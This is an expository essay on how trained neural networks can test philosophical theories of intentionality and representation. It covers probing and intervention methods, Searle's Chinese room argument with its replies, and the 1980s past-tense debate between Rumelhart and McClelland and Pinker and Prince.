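# Trained neural networks as tests of philosophical theories of agency and representation

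## Theories of mind, trained networks and what a test can show

A theory of agency or representation is an account of what a system needs to have a goal, hold a belief, possess a concept or use a word with meaning. Philosophers developed most of these theories with people and animals in mind. They can also try them on trained neural networks, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such networks can play chess or answer questions, and researchers can read and change every number inside them.

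The accounts mostly try to explain intentionality, the property of being about something. (The word has nothing special to do with doing things on purpose.) For example, a spectator might explain a chess program's queen move by saying that the program wants to win and thinks the move will win. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Each is an attitude (wanting or thinking) directed at a proposition (that the program wins, or that the queen move wins). The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since a program that expects to lose its queen will play very differently from one that aims to lose it.

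Whether the program literally wants to win, as the spectator said, depends on what a desire is. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a desire because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The material doesn't matter, so a system made of silicon could have desires. On this view, the program wants to win if something in it plays the causal role of a desire to win. Representationalists also require an inner state that represents winning, with the right content (what it stands for) and the right causal role. The two views are compatible, and Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, held both.

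Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational. On this view, if "it wants to win" predicts a system's moves in a game better than any rival description, then the system does want to win. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the most famous version. Interpretationists differ over what evidence an interpreter may use. Donald Davidson allowed only behaviour, while David Lewis, in 1974, imagined an interpreter who must use all the physical facts about a man, Karl, to work out what Karl believes, desires and means.

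### What there is to look at

A chess network takes in a position, coded as a list of numbers, and outputs a score for each legal move. Between input and output are layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the network's first moves are random too. Engineers train the network by giving it a position, comparing its scores with a target (say, the move a master chose), calculating whether a slight increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They call this procedure gradient descent. After millions of rounds, the network plays decent chess. Engineers train language models in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the target.

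After training, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations, the numbers its units compute, change with every position in the input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this to an old philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, a standing belief like this would be in the weights, and a judgment being made right now would be in the activations.

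There is little to discover about the variables in an ordinary hand-written program, because a programmer put each one there, including any called "queen attacked", but nobody writes the inner states of a trained network. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), researchers know every weight exactly, can alter the computation at any point and can repeat an experiment perfectly, yet they still do not understand how the network does what it does. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, and its two basic tools are the probe and the intervention.

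A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose she wants to know whether the chess network encodes the fact that its queen is under attack. She runs positions through the network, writes down the activations of two units, and labels each position by looking at the board. With invented numbers:

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Queen under attack? | Unit 1 − Unit 2 − 0.5 |
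|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | yes | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | yes | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | no | −1.5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | no | −1.5 |

The difference between the two units' activations separates the dangerous positions from the safe ones, though neither unit does so alone. Unit 1 is higher in safe position D than in dangerous position A, and unit 2 is 3 in one position of each kind. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, here 1 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2 − 0.5, with a positive score meaning "under attack". The researcher then tests the formula on positions not used to fit it. For example, activations of 6 and 3 give a score of 2.5, and she checks the board to see whether the queen is attacked. Real probes use the same arithmetic on hundreds or thousands of activations, and they make mistakes.

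High decoding accuracy shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

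To test whether the network uses these activations, the researcher subtracts 1.5 from unit 1 and adds 1.5 to unit 2 in position B, leaving the board unchanged. The activations become 3.5 and 4.5, and the probe's score changes from 1.5 to −1.5. She then lets the network finish its computation from the altered activations and checks which move it outputs. If the network would have moved its queen to safety but now leaves it in place, it was using the activations. As a control, she adds 1.5 to both units, a change of the same size that leaves the score at 1.5. The network should still move the queen to safety. If it doesn't, the first result may show only that the network plays badly when its activations are disrupted.

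Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for calling an activation pattern a representation of something: it carries information about that thing, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can be wrong. The probe tests the first condition and the intervention tests the second. To test the third, a researcher would look for positions in which the score is positive although a pawn blocks the attacker's path, and in which the network wastes a move saving a queen that was never in danger.

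Researchers often intervene on language models through activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they run a model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and see whether the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". They repeat this for each component to find the ones that matter for the answer. Even then, as Millière and Buckner admit, the same kind of evidence can often lend some support to several incompatible interpretations of what a component represents.

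That last difficulty is partly philosophical. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it is about. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the chess example, the vehicle is the difference between two activations. Its content could be "my queen is under attack", "my most valuable piece is under attack", or "this is a pattern that tends to come before a loss". In the four positions of the table, all three might be true or false together. More positions would separate some of the readings, but at some point one needs a theory of what makes a state have one content and not another.

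### Chalmers's testbed

Chalmers calls the study of that question psychosemantics, after a book by Fodor. With a complete psychosemantic theory and full knowledge of a network's computation and the relevant parts of its surroundings, researchers could in principle write what he calls a thought log, a running list of the network's attitudes. His sample entry, from chess, lists a goal of winning the game, a judgment held with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, a goal of making that move, and then the move. No such theory exists, but Chalmers expects work on networks to help produce better ones, and adds that "at a minimum, AI will provide a great testbed for these theories".

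The proposal has some basis because the leading theories and the laboratory methods already concern the same properties. Most theories of content appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Probes measure something close to the information, and interventions measure something close to its use.

A testbed is useful only if a theory can fail on it, and it isn't obvious how one would fail here. Nobody has an independent list of the chess network's beliefs to check a theory's answers against. If a theory implies that the network has no desires at all, its defender can simply accept that. Chalmers partly avoids the problem by using "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind (even a thermostat has a goal in this sense), and he suspects that disputes over which systems *really* believe are partly verbal. His approach makes the theories easier to apply to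 a network but no easier to refute. To see how a theory could be refuted, one has to look at the form of the claim being tested.

### What a result can do to a theory

A trained network can most clearly test a claim of the form "no X without Y". Suppose someone holds that nothing can play master-level chess without searching through sequences of future moves. One network that plays at that level without searching refutes the claim, even if a thousand others fail to reach that level. Even *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a defence of linguistics against large claims made for language models, grants that models can supply such existence proofs by showing that a certain procedure is one way to get a certain ability.

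A network is a counterexample to the claim that X requires Y only if it has X and lacks Y, and both need checking. The network may appear to have X without having it. In 2023 Kosinski found that the language model GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on classic tests of understanding that another person has a false belief. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that left the reasoning the same, and performance fell sharply. The network may also have Y even though nobody built it in. For example, a network that wasn't built to search may have learned to search during training. Its behaviour may not reveal this, so establishing a counterexample of any philosophical interest usually requires examining the network's internal workings.

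Two theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same system. Imagine two chess programs that always make the same moves, one by computing through states like those in the table, the other by looking up each position in a huge list of positions and replies. (Such lists exist for endings with seven pieces or fewer.) An interpretationist who goes by behaviour alone has to credit both programs with the same desire to win, while a representationalist can credit only the first. The comparison doesn't settle which theory is right, but it shows what each side has to accept. Theories can also disagree about whether a system's history matters. Some philosophers hold that a state's content depends on the function for which evolution or learning shaped it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) challenges evolutionary versions of this view with the case of a system that has the right organisation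 but the wrong past. Engineers can build something close to such a system by compiling a program written in a language called RASP directly into a network's weights, without training. The example is imperfect because the designers' purposes are also a kind of history.

A network can also show that a theory is not yet definite enough to apply. Representationalism requires an inner representation, so applying it requires a way to tell what counts as one. Researchers often look for candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the first network's activations as a handful of active items from a very large stock. Depending on the settings they choose, they get a few coarse items or many fine ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one inventory. They conclude that there need be no single correct way to divide up a network,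 and that the best division depends on what one wants to explain. A representationalist may agree, but then whether the chess network has a representation of winning could also depend on what one wants to explain, which would bring representationalism uncomfortably close to interpretationism.

### When a test fails

Suppose a probe finds no trace of a goal in the chess network. The theory that goals need inner representations may be false, or the network may be too small or too badly trained to have a goal. The goal may also be there but encoded nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe cannot detect it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out at the start of the twentieth century that a physics experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the apparatus and the conditions. A failed prediction therefore does not show whether the hypothesis or one of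 the assumptions is wrong.

Trained networks offer many examples of Duhem's problem. Models trained to match pictures with captions were poor at telling apart captions that use the same words in a different order. The fault could have been in the training or in the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Millière and Buckner report that it was largely in the training. The matching task can be solved while ignoring word order, so the models learned to ignore it. When researchers kept the transformer and trained it to write captions instead, it did far better. Duhem's problem had a practical solution here because researchers could change the training while keeping the same type of architecture, which is possible in few sciences of the mind.

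When a network fails, researchers may blame its training or design, and not the theory, without running the experiment that would check this. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) discusses pictures altered imperceptibly so that a network labels an obvious panda a gibbon. Researchers who take a network's successes as evidence that it resembles human vision seldom take such failures as evidence that it doesn't. They tend to conclude that the network needs different training or a different design. That may well be right in a given case, but researchers aren't testing a theory if they count every success in its favour and attribute every failure to something else.

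### The objection from the brain

Guest and Martin mainly object to what researchers infer from successful results. If a network works as the brain does, its output should correlate with human behaviour and brain recordings. Researchers observe the correlation and infer that the network works as the brain does, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but you can't learn what is inside one by looking at the other. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

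*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which networks reach the right answer in a way no human does. When experimenters added to each photograph a single pixel that indicated its category, networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the object. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin see a cat, while networks often classify the image by the skin.

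An experiment by Dujmović and colleagues tested a common way of measuring how alike a network and a brain are. For every pair of pictures in a set, researchers record how much the pattern of activity in the brain differs between the two pictures, and how much the pattern in the network differs. They then correlate the two lists of differences. Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures by patches of pixels planted in them, and compared these networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. When the patches were suitably placed, the networks scored as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. So a network can score high on this measure even if it processes images in a completely different way from the brain.

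Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, found that as vision networks grew larger and more accurate, their strategies moved further from human ones. Schrimpf and others object in a commentary that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives. That is a fair point about which model a vision scientist should use in the meantime, but it doesn't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a good score.

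How much of this carries over to philosophy again depends on the claim. A network that recognises objects by texture is no evidence against the claim that humans recognise them by shape. But if it really does recognise objects, it refutes the claim that nothing could do so without representing their shape, however little the network resembles a brain. Many of the famous arguments about machines and minds make claims of this second kind, about every possible system. Others conclude that people must think by means of Y because nothing else could produce X. A network that produces X without Y removes that reason for believing that people use Y, though they may still use it. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) makes the related point that one can accept multiple realizability and still treat both brains and networks as sources of insight into cognition.

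A network's likeness to humans matters when the claim being tested specifies human conditions. If the claim is that no one could learn a grammar *from what a child hears* without inborn knowledge of it, a model trained on a large part of the internet is not a counterexample, because it has had orders of magnitude more text than any child. Millière and Buckner suggest training models on realistic data in something like a child's circumstances. If such a model learned the grammar, the result would be much harder to dismiss.

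## The Chinese room argument of 1980 and its first replies

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could make a computer understand a language just by running on it. This is the most widely discussed claim about all possible machines.

Searle had in mind programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including stories about restaurants. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers would infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give answers like this because they contained a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in a restaurant. Searle meant his argument to apply also to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, to SHRDLU, Terry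 Winograd's program for discussing and moving simulated blocks, and to any other computer program.

Searle was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. He was careful not to attribute strong AI to Schank himself. Schank wrote that his program SAM understands stories, but he defined the term. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his definition: SAM understands a story if it can build a linked causal chain representing what took place.

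### The room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they pass in a third batch, with rules for handing certain symbols back. To follow the rules, he identifies every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the rules the program, and they call the symbols he hands back the answers.

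In time the answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker. Searle also receives stories in English and answers questions about them, and to a reader outside, both sets of answers are equally good. But he knows the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. So he is running the program without understanding any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

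The rule book could be any program, because a person with enough time and paper could follow it. It need not be a list of ready-made replies like the one in Ned Block's imaginary lookup-table machine. In the 1940s, Alan Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing the game. A person could also do all the multiplications and additions of a trained chess network by hand.

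### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning as a short proof:

1. Computer programs are purely syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form, without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have semantic content. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
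4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither the same as minds nor enough to produce them.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, though Dennett denies that people have content in the strong sense Searle intends. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which the room is supposed to establish. In *Could a Machine Think?*, a companion article in *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) objected that premise 3 is almost the same claim as the conclusion. Defenders of strong AI think that the right symbol manipulation, properly connected to inputs and outputs, is enough for meaning, so they have no reason to grant the premise.

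To show how such a thought experiment can mislead, the Churchlands described a man waving a magnet in a dark room. James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet produces such waves, but their frequency is too low for the eye to detect, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Because the room stays dark, a sceptic might wrongly reject Maxwell's theory. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they denied that its apparent lack of meaning shows what symbol manipulation can or cannot produce, when so little is known about what meaning consists in.

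Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols have none. But a *running* program does have physical effects, which brings premise 1 into question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers parodied the argument in 1996 by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about following a recipe from a fact about the written recipe.

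Searle had anticipated an appeal to the machine's physics. If the physics produces understanding, he said, then the program doesn't, and strong AI is still false, since its defenders hold that any hardware that can run the program will do. But all machines running the program also share a pattern of causes and effects, which is distinct from both the program on paper and the particular hardware. Each state leads to the next, and would have led to a different one had the input been different. A defender of strong AI can say that this pattern produces understanding, which Searle's dilemma doesn't rule out.

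### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. The man is one part of this system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. If they are right, the man's ignorance of Chinese does not support premise 3.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything in the room and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that the only reason to say the system understood was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He thought that if a program between input and output were enough, we would have to say that stomachs understand too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

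The memorised version relies on the questionable assumption that if anything inside the man understands Chinese, then he understands it. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) compared the man to a Mr Hyde who carries out a process called Dr Jekyll in his head. Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Hyde does not. Computers do something similar whenever one program runs another.

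The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside the room asking it, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies won't give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them is little evidence that no one does.

None of this shows that a second mind exists. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that an understanding of Chinese could accompany the man's calculations without affecting his own consciousness at all, and Penrose may be right. But Searle needed to show that nothing in the system understands Chinese, and he showed only that the man doesn't.

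### The robot reply

People at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The robot could see hamburgers and pick them up, instead of answering questions about them from a script. This reply doesn't dispute any of the three premises. Its defenders can accept that a program by itself isn't enough for understanding and still hold that a programmed machine with the right connections to the world would understand.

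Searle pointed out that the robot reply already gives up strong AI as he had defined it. He also thought the robot would understand no more than a computer without a body. If the man were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he receives could come from its camera, and some of those he hands out could move its legs. He would still be handling symbols without knowing where they came from or what they did.

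Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle's answer to the robot reply was wrong. He granted that a little man shuffling symbols inside the robot's head is the wrong causal connection between a symbol and a hamburger, but argued that this doesn't show every causal connection is wrong. This seems a good answer, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was. Stevan Harnad later made that question famous as the symbol grounding problem.

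### The brain simulator reply

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested replacing scripts with a simulation of every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They asked how the speaker could understand Chinese if such a program doesn't. This reply also targets premise 3, since the simulation is still a program.

Searle imagined the man in the room operating a system of water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man uses a rule book to find which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the neurons' firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states. He compared this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't leave anyone wet.

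Whether a simulation of understanding would itself understand depends on what sort of thing understanding is. A simulated storm isn't a storm, but a computer that simulates a chess player's moves arguably does play chess. If understanding is more like playing chess, a good enough simulation of it would be understanding.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, replied by imagining a patient whose brain cells are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. The patient goes on talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some point the words stop meaning anything to him. This raises the questions of when that happens and whether he would notice. He could never tell anyone, since the chips guarantee that he says what he would have said anyway. Searle can accept this consequence without contradiction, but he must then allow that a person could lose all understanding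 without any outward sign.

The Churchlands put their hopes in neural networks, which they thought worked more like brains than Schank's programs did. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. None of them knows Chinese. One man with a rule book could also do the whole calculation, more slowly, because a step-by-step computer can compute anything that a parallel one can. The Churchlands had already suggested that a big enough gym might understand as a whole, as a brain does although none of its neurons understands anything. Searle agreed that this was possible but said that the understanding would have nothing to do with computation. He is surely right that if his argument works against Schank's programs, it works against trained networks too.

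### The other minds reply

According to another reply from Yale, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behaviour, so we should judge a computer that behaves the same way by the same standard. This is an objection to Searle's right to say that the room lacks understanding when it passes every test that people pass, rather than to his premises.

Searle answered the other minds reply briefly, writing that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but if understanding makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection couldn't have favoured it over a perfect imitation, and it becomes unclear why people have it. Searle can point out that other people have brains like his, which gives him a reason to treat their behaviour as evidence of understanding, but this doesn't help him judge a fluent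 visitor from another planet.

### Understanding, intentionality and consciousness

People use the Chinese room to argue that programs are not enough for understanding, for intentionality or for consciousness, but these are separate claims. A dog presumably has beliefs about its dinner, and so has intentionality, but it doesn't understand Chinese. Some philosophers think a program could understand language without being conscious. Searle wrote mostly about understanding and intentionality in 1980, but by 2010 he described the result as being about "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change.

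The thought experiment best supports the claim about understanding, at least as it applies to the man, because someone who can't tell whether a story is about restaurants or railways doesn't understand it.

The Chinese room argument tells us less about intentionality than about understanding. A photograph of Turing is about Turing even if the person holding it thinks it shows someone else. In the same way, a symbol in the room might be about hamburgers even if the man handling it doesn't know this. Whether the symbol is about hamburgers depends on what gives a state its content, and the man can't settle that by looking at the symbol.

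The man can report only on his own consciousness. If the memorised program had experiences separate from his, he wouldn't know. Searle links intentionality to consciousness by holding that an intentional state must be one that could at least become conscious. A reader who rejects that link can hold that a program has states that are about things but lacks consciousness. If content depends on information and use, probes and interventions on networks could provide evidence of intentionality without showing anything about consciousness.

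### What the argument predicts

Searle granted from the start that a machine could behave perfectly, so his argument sets no limit on what engineers can get a machine to do. It is consistent with a computer that can only discuss restaurants and with one that talks better than any human. Language models now routinely converse fluently, and people have cited them both for and against Searle, but his argument already allowed for this fluency.

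In 1972, Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs following explicit rules would lack the background knowledge and common sense that people bring to a situation. A program of that kind that coped well with ordinary life would have counted against Dreyfus's view, whereas no improvement in a program's answers could count against Searle's.

Searle accepted that machines could think, since brains are machines, and he said that an artificial system with the same causal powers would think too. He considered it an empirical question whether silicon could have those powers, but he gave engineers no way to check for them. He even agreed that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a sufficiently humanlike robot until one discovered that it was running a formal program. On that view, looking inside a computer could give us a reason to stop attributing a mind to it, but no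 program we found there, however sophisticated, could give us a reason to resume.

Searle made one claim that others could test, which was that the same symbols can be read in unlimited ways. To show that symbols have no meaning of their own, he imagined getting bored in the room and deciding that the Chinese characters stood for chess moves, while an onlooker might read them as stock-market predictions. In a draft, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1989) objected that this is false of any text of reasonable length. If the character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM every time it appears, and each sentence restricts what the other characters can mean, so the scheme soon breaks down. For the same reason, an English message in a simple substitution cipher generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. One can invent a language in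 which a Chinese conversation is a stock-market forecast, but its rules would be about as long as the conversation and would grow with it.

McCarthy's point takes away one of Searle's grounds for thinking that the symbols have no meaning of their own. It doesn't prove that they mean anything *to the room*, since Searle could say that even a unique interpretation is still the interpreter's. McCarthy went on to imagine a scientist who looks inside a Chinese-speaking program's memory, matches structures there to beliefs and goals, and uses these to explain what the program says. He thought the chance that a substantially different set would work equally well was about the same as the chance that all the air in a room would gather at one end. He added that he couldn't yet challenge Searle to find such a set, because no program in 1989 could hold a sensible general conversation.

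## The past-tense debate over rules and associations, from 1986

Searle's argument was consistent with any output a program might produce. In the same decade, psychologists who studied how children learn verbs relied on an argument that a single working network could undermine.

The argument began from a pattern in children's speech. At first a child uses only a few past tenses, most of them irregular, such as "came", "went" and "took", and gets them right. Later she starts to say "comed" and "goed", and sometimes "camed" or "wented", alongside the correct forms. These errors fade over several years. Psychologists call them overregularisations, and they call the sequence U-shaped because her accuracy falls and then recovers.

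A child who says "goed" can't have copied it from adults, who don't say it. Jean Berko found in 1958 that children who learn a made-up verb such as "rick" will often say "ricked" without having heard it. Many psychologists therefore took "goed" as a sign that children learn a rule. On this view, a child memorises some past tenses, then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns the exceptions.

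In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) tried to get the same errors from a network that contained no explicit rule. They opposed the view that a child's rules are something like sentences, stored in a part of the mind she can't consult. They illustrated the alternative with an example from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates, in which the cells of a honeycomb get their regular shape from balls of wax pressing on each other. A rule can describe this shape even though the wax contains no representation of the rule. If grammar is like this, representationalists are wrong that following a grammatical rule requires an inner representation of it.

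### How the network worked

Rumelhart and McClelland had to represent each verb, an ordered string of sounds, as a set of units that are on or off. They adapted a scheme by Wayne Wickelgren that lists each sound with its two neighbours. If # marks the edge of a word and A stands for the vowel, "came" becomes three triples: #kA, kAm and Am#. The scheme doesn't need to record the order of the triples, because their overlaps show how they fit together.

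With 35 sounds there are about 43,000 possible triples, too many to give each its own unit, so Rumelhart and McClelland used units that respond to features of the sounds. For example, one unit comes on for any stop or nasal consonant followed by a vowel and another stop or nasal. The triple kAm switches it on, and so do the words "pat" and "map". Each triple switches on 16 of the 460 units, so "came", which has three triples, switches on at most 48. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on most of the units for slightly different triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar-sounding verbs.

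The network itself, a "pattern associator", had 460 input units for the verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all of them zero at the start. There were no layers in between. To produce a past tense, the network adds up, for each output unit, the weights from the input units that are on. If this sum is *net*, the output unit comes on with probability

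1 / (1 + e^(−(*net* − θ)/T))

where θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the network is. Suppose three input units are on, each with a weight of 15 to some output unit, and θ is 0 and T is 15. Then *net* is 45, and the output unit comes on about 95% of the time.

The learning procedure compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the procedure adds 1 to the unit's weight from each active input unit and lowers its threshold by 1. If a unit is on and should be off, the procedure subtracts 1 from those weights and raises the threshold by 1. If a unit is correct, its weights and threshold stay the same.

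Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy version with eight input and eight output units to show why this leads to overregularisation. Each "verb" was a set of three numbers, the first from 1 to 3, the second from 4 to 6, and the third either 7 or 8. The regular past tense kept the first two numbers and switched the third, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. One exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same.

They first trained the toy network on just these two verbs, 20 times each. It got each output unit right about 90% of the time, and it learned the exception as easily as the regular verb. Then they trained it on all 18 possible verbs, of which 17 were regular. After ten rounds it was wrongly turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, because 17 verbs changed the weights to favour swapping and only one changed them the other way. But the weights change only when the network makes a mistake, so once it had nearly mastered the regular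 verbs, the exception had more influence on the weights. After 500 rounds the network got the exception right nearly every time, because it had developed strong connections from units 1 and 4 to output unit 7.

### What it learned

For the full network, Rumelhart and McClelland started with ten very frequent verbs, eight irregular (come, get, give, take, go, have, make and feel) and two regular (look and live). They trained the network on each verb ten times, to imitate a small child who knows a few common words. Then they added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network 190 more times on the full set of 420.

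During the first ten rounds the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. When the new verbs were added, its performance on irregular verbs dropped. From about the 11th round to the 30th, its output was stronger for forms such as "gived" and "gaved" combined than for correct forms such as "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

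The network also matched children in some details. Preschool children tend to leave a verb unchanged in the past tense if it already ends in *t* or *d*, as with "hit", and the network developed the same tendency. Children overregularise verbs like "blow" most and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least, and the network's order was similar. Errors like "wented" become more common relative to errors like "goed" as children get older, and they also became relatively stronger as the network trained.

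Rumelhart and McClelland then switched learning off and tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. The network generated its own answers only in this test. In the others, they supplied a few candidates and measured how well each fitted the output, because having the network generate answers every time would have taken more than three years of computer time. For 60 of the 72 new regular verbs, the correct past tense was among the answers that scored above a threshold. The network regularised most of the 14 new irregular verbs ("catched", "digged"), though it also produced "wept" and "clung".

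### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

The fullest reply came from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the network a *tour de force*, then went through it piece by piece and rejected it as an account of children. (Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units.)

They objected to the sound code. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain exactly the same set of triples, so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and speakers have often swapped sounds in this way ("bird" was once "brid"). The code also made reversing a word as easy to learn as leaving it unchanged, but no language forms words by reversing them.

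Later networks dealt with many of these problems. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach replaced the triples with slots for the position of each sound in the word. Their paper, *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, argued that Pinker and Prince had found faults in one network, not in the idea behind it. But Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation had relied heavily on the code, which determined which verbs counted as similar, so changing the code also changed the explanation.

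Pinker and Prince also rescored the network's answers for new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had counted "guard" as a success because "guarded" was among the network's answers, even though "guard" was another. By the stricter count, the network gave a wrong answer or no answer for 24 of the 72 regular verbs (33%). It had no answer above the threshold for "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" or "glare". It produced "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and it added the past-tense ending twice to several verbs, as in "typeded".

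Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense for made-up verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such tasks understate children's ability, and that children grow into adults, who can always form the past tense of "soak". They blamed the network's failures on its inability to represent a stem in general. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any verb, however strange it sounds, whereas the network had only connections from particular sounds to particular sounds.

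This was partly due to flaws in the 1986 design. In 1993 Charles Ling and Marin Marinov wrote a symbolic learning program that did better on unseen verbs than the networks of the time, but a later network outperformed it.

Homophones raised a different problem, because a network that receives only sounds has to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, even though their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". MacWhinney and Leinbach avoided this problem by adding some features of meaning to the input. Verbs made from nouns are harder. A baseball player who hits a fly ball that someone catches "flied out", not "flew out", and a general "ringed" the city with artillery. Pinker and Prince explained that irregularity belongs to verb roots, and a verb made from a noun has no verb root, so it gets the regular ending.

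They doubted that meaning could explain past tenses like "flied out". "Come" and "go" keep their irregular past tenses even in far-fetched senses, and "understand" becomes "understood" although it has nothing to do with standing. In 2002, however, Michael Ramscar found that meaning does affect how people inflect a made-up verb. Adults were more likely to turn "frink" into "frank" if it meant something like drinking than if it meant something like blinking. This shows that people use meaning when they inflect verbs, but it doesn't show that meaning explains "flied out".

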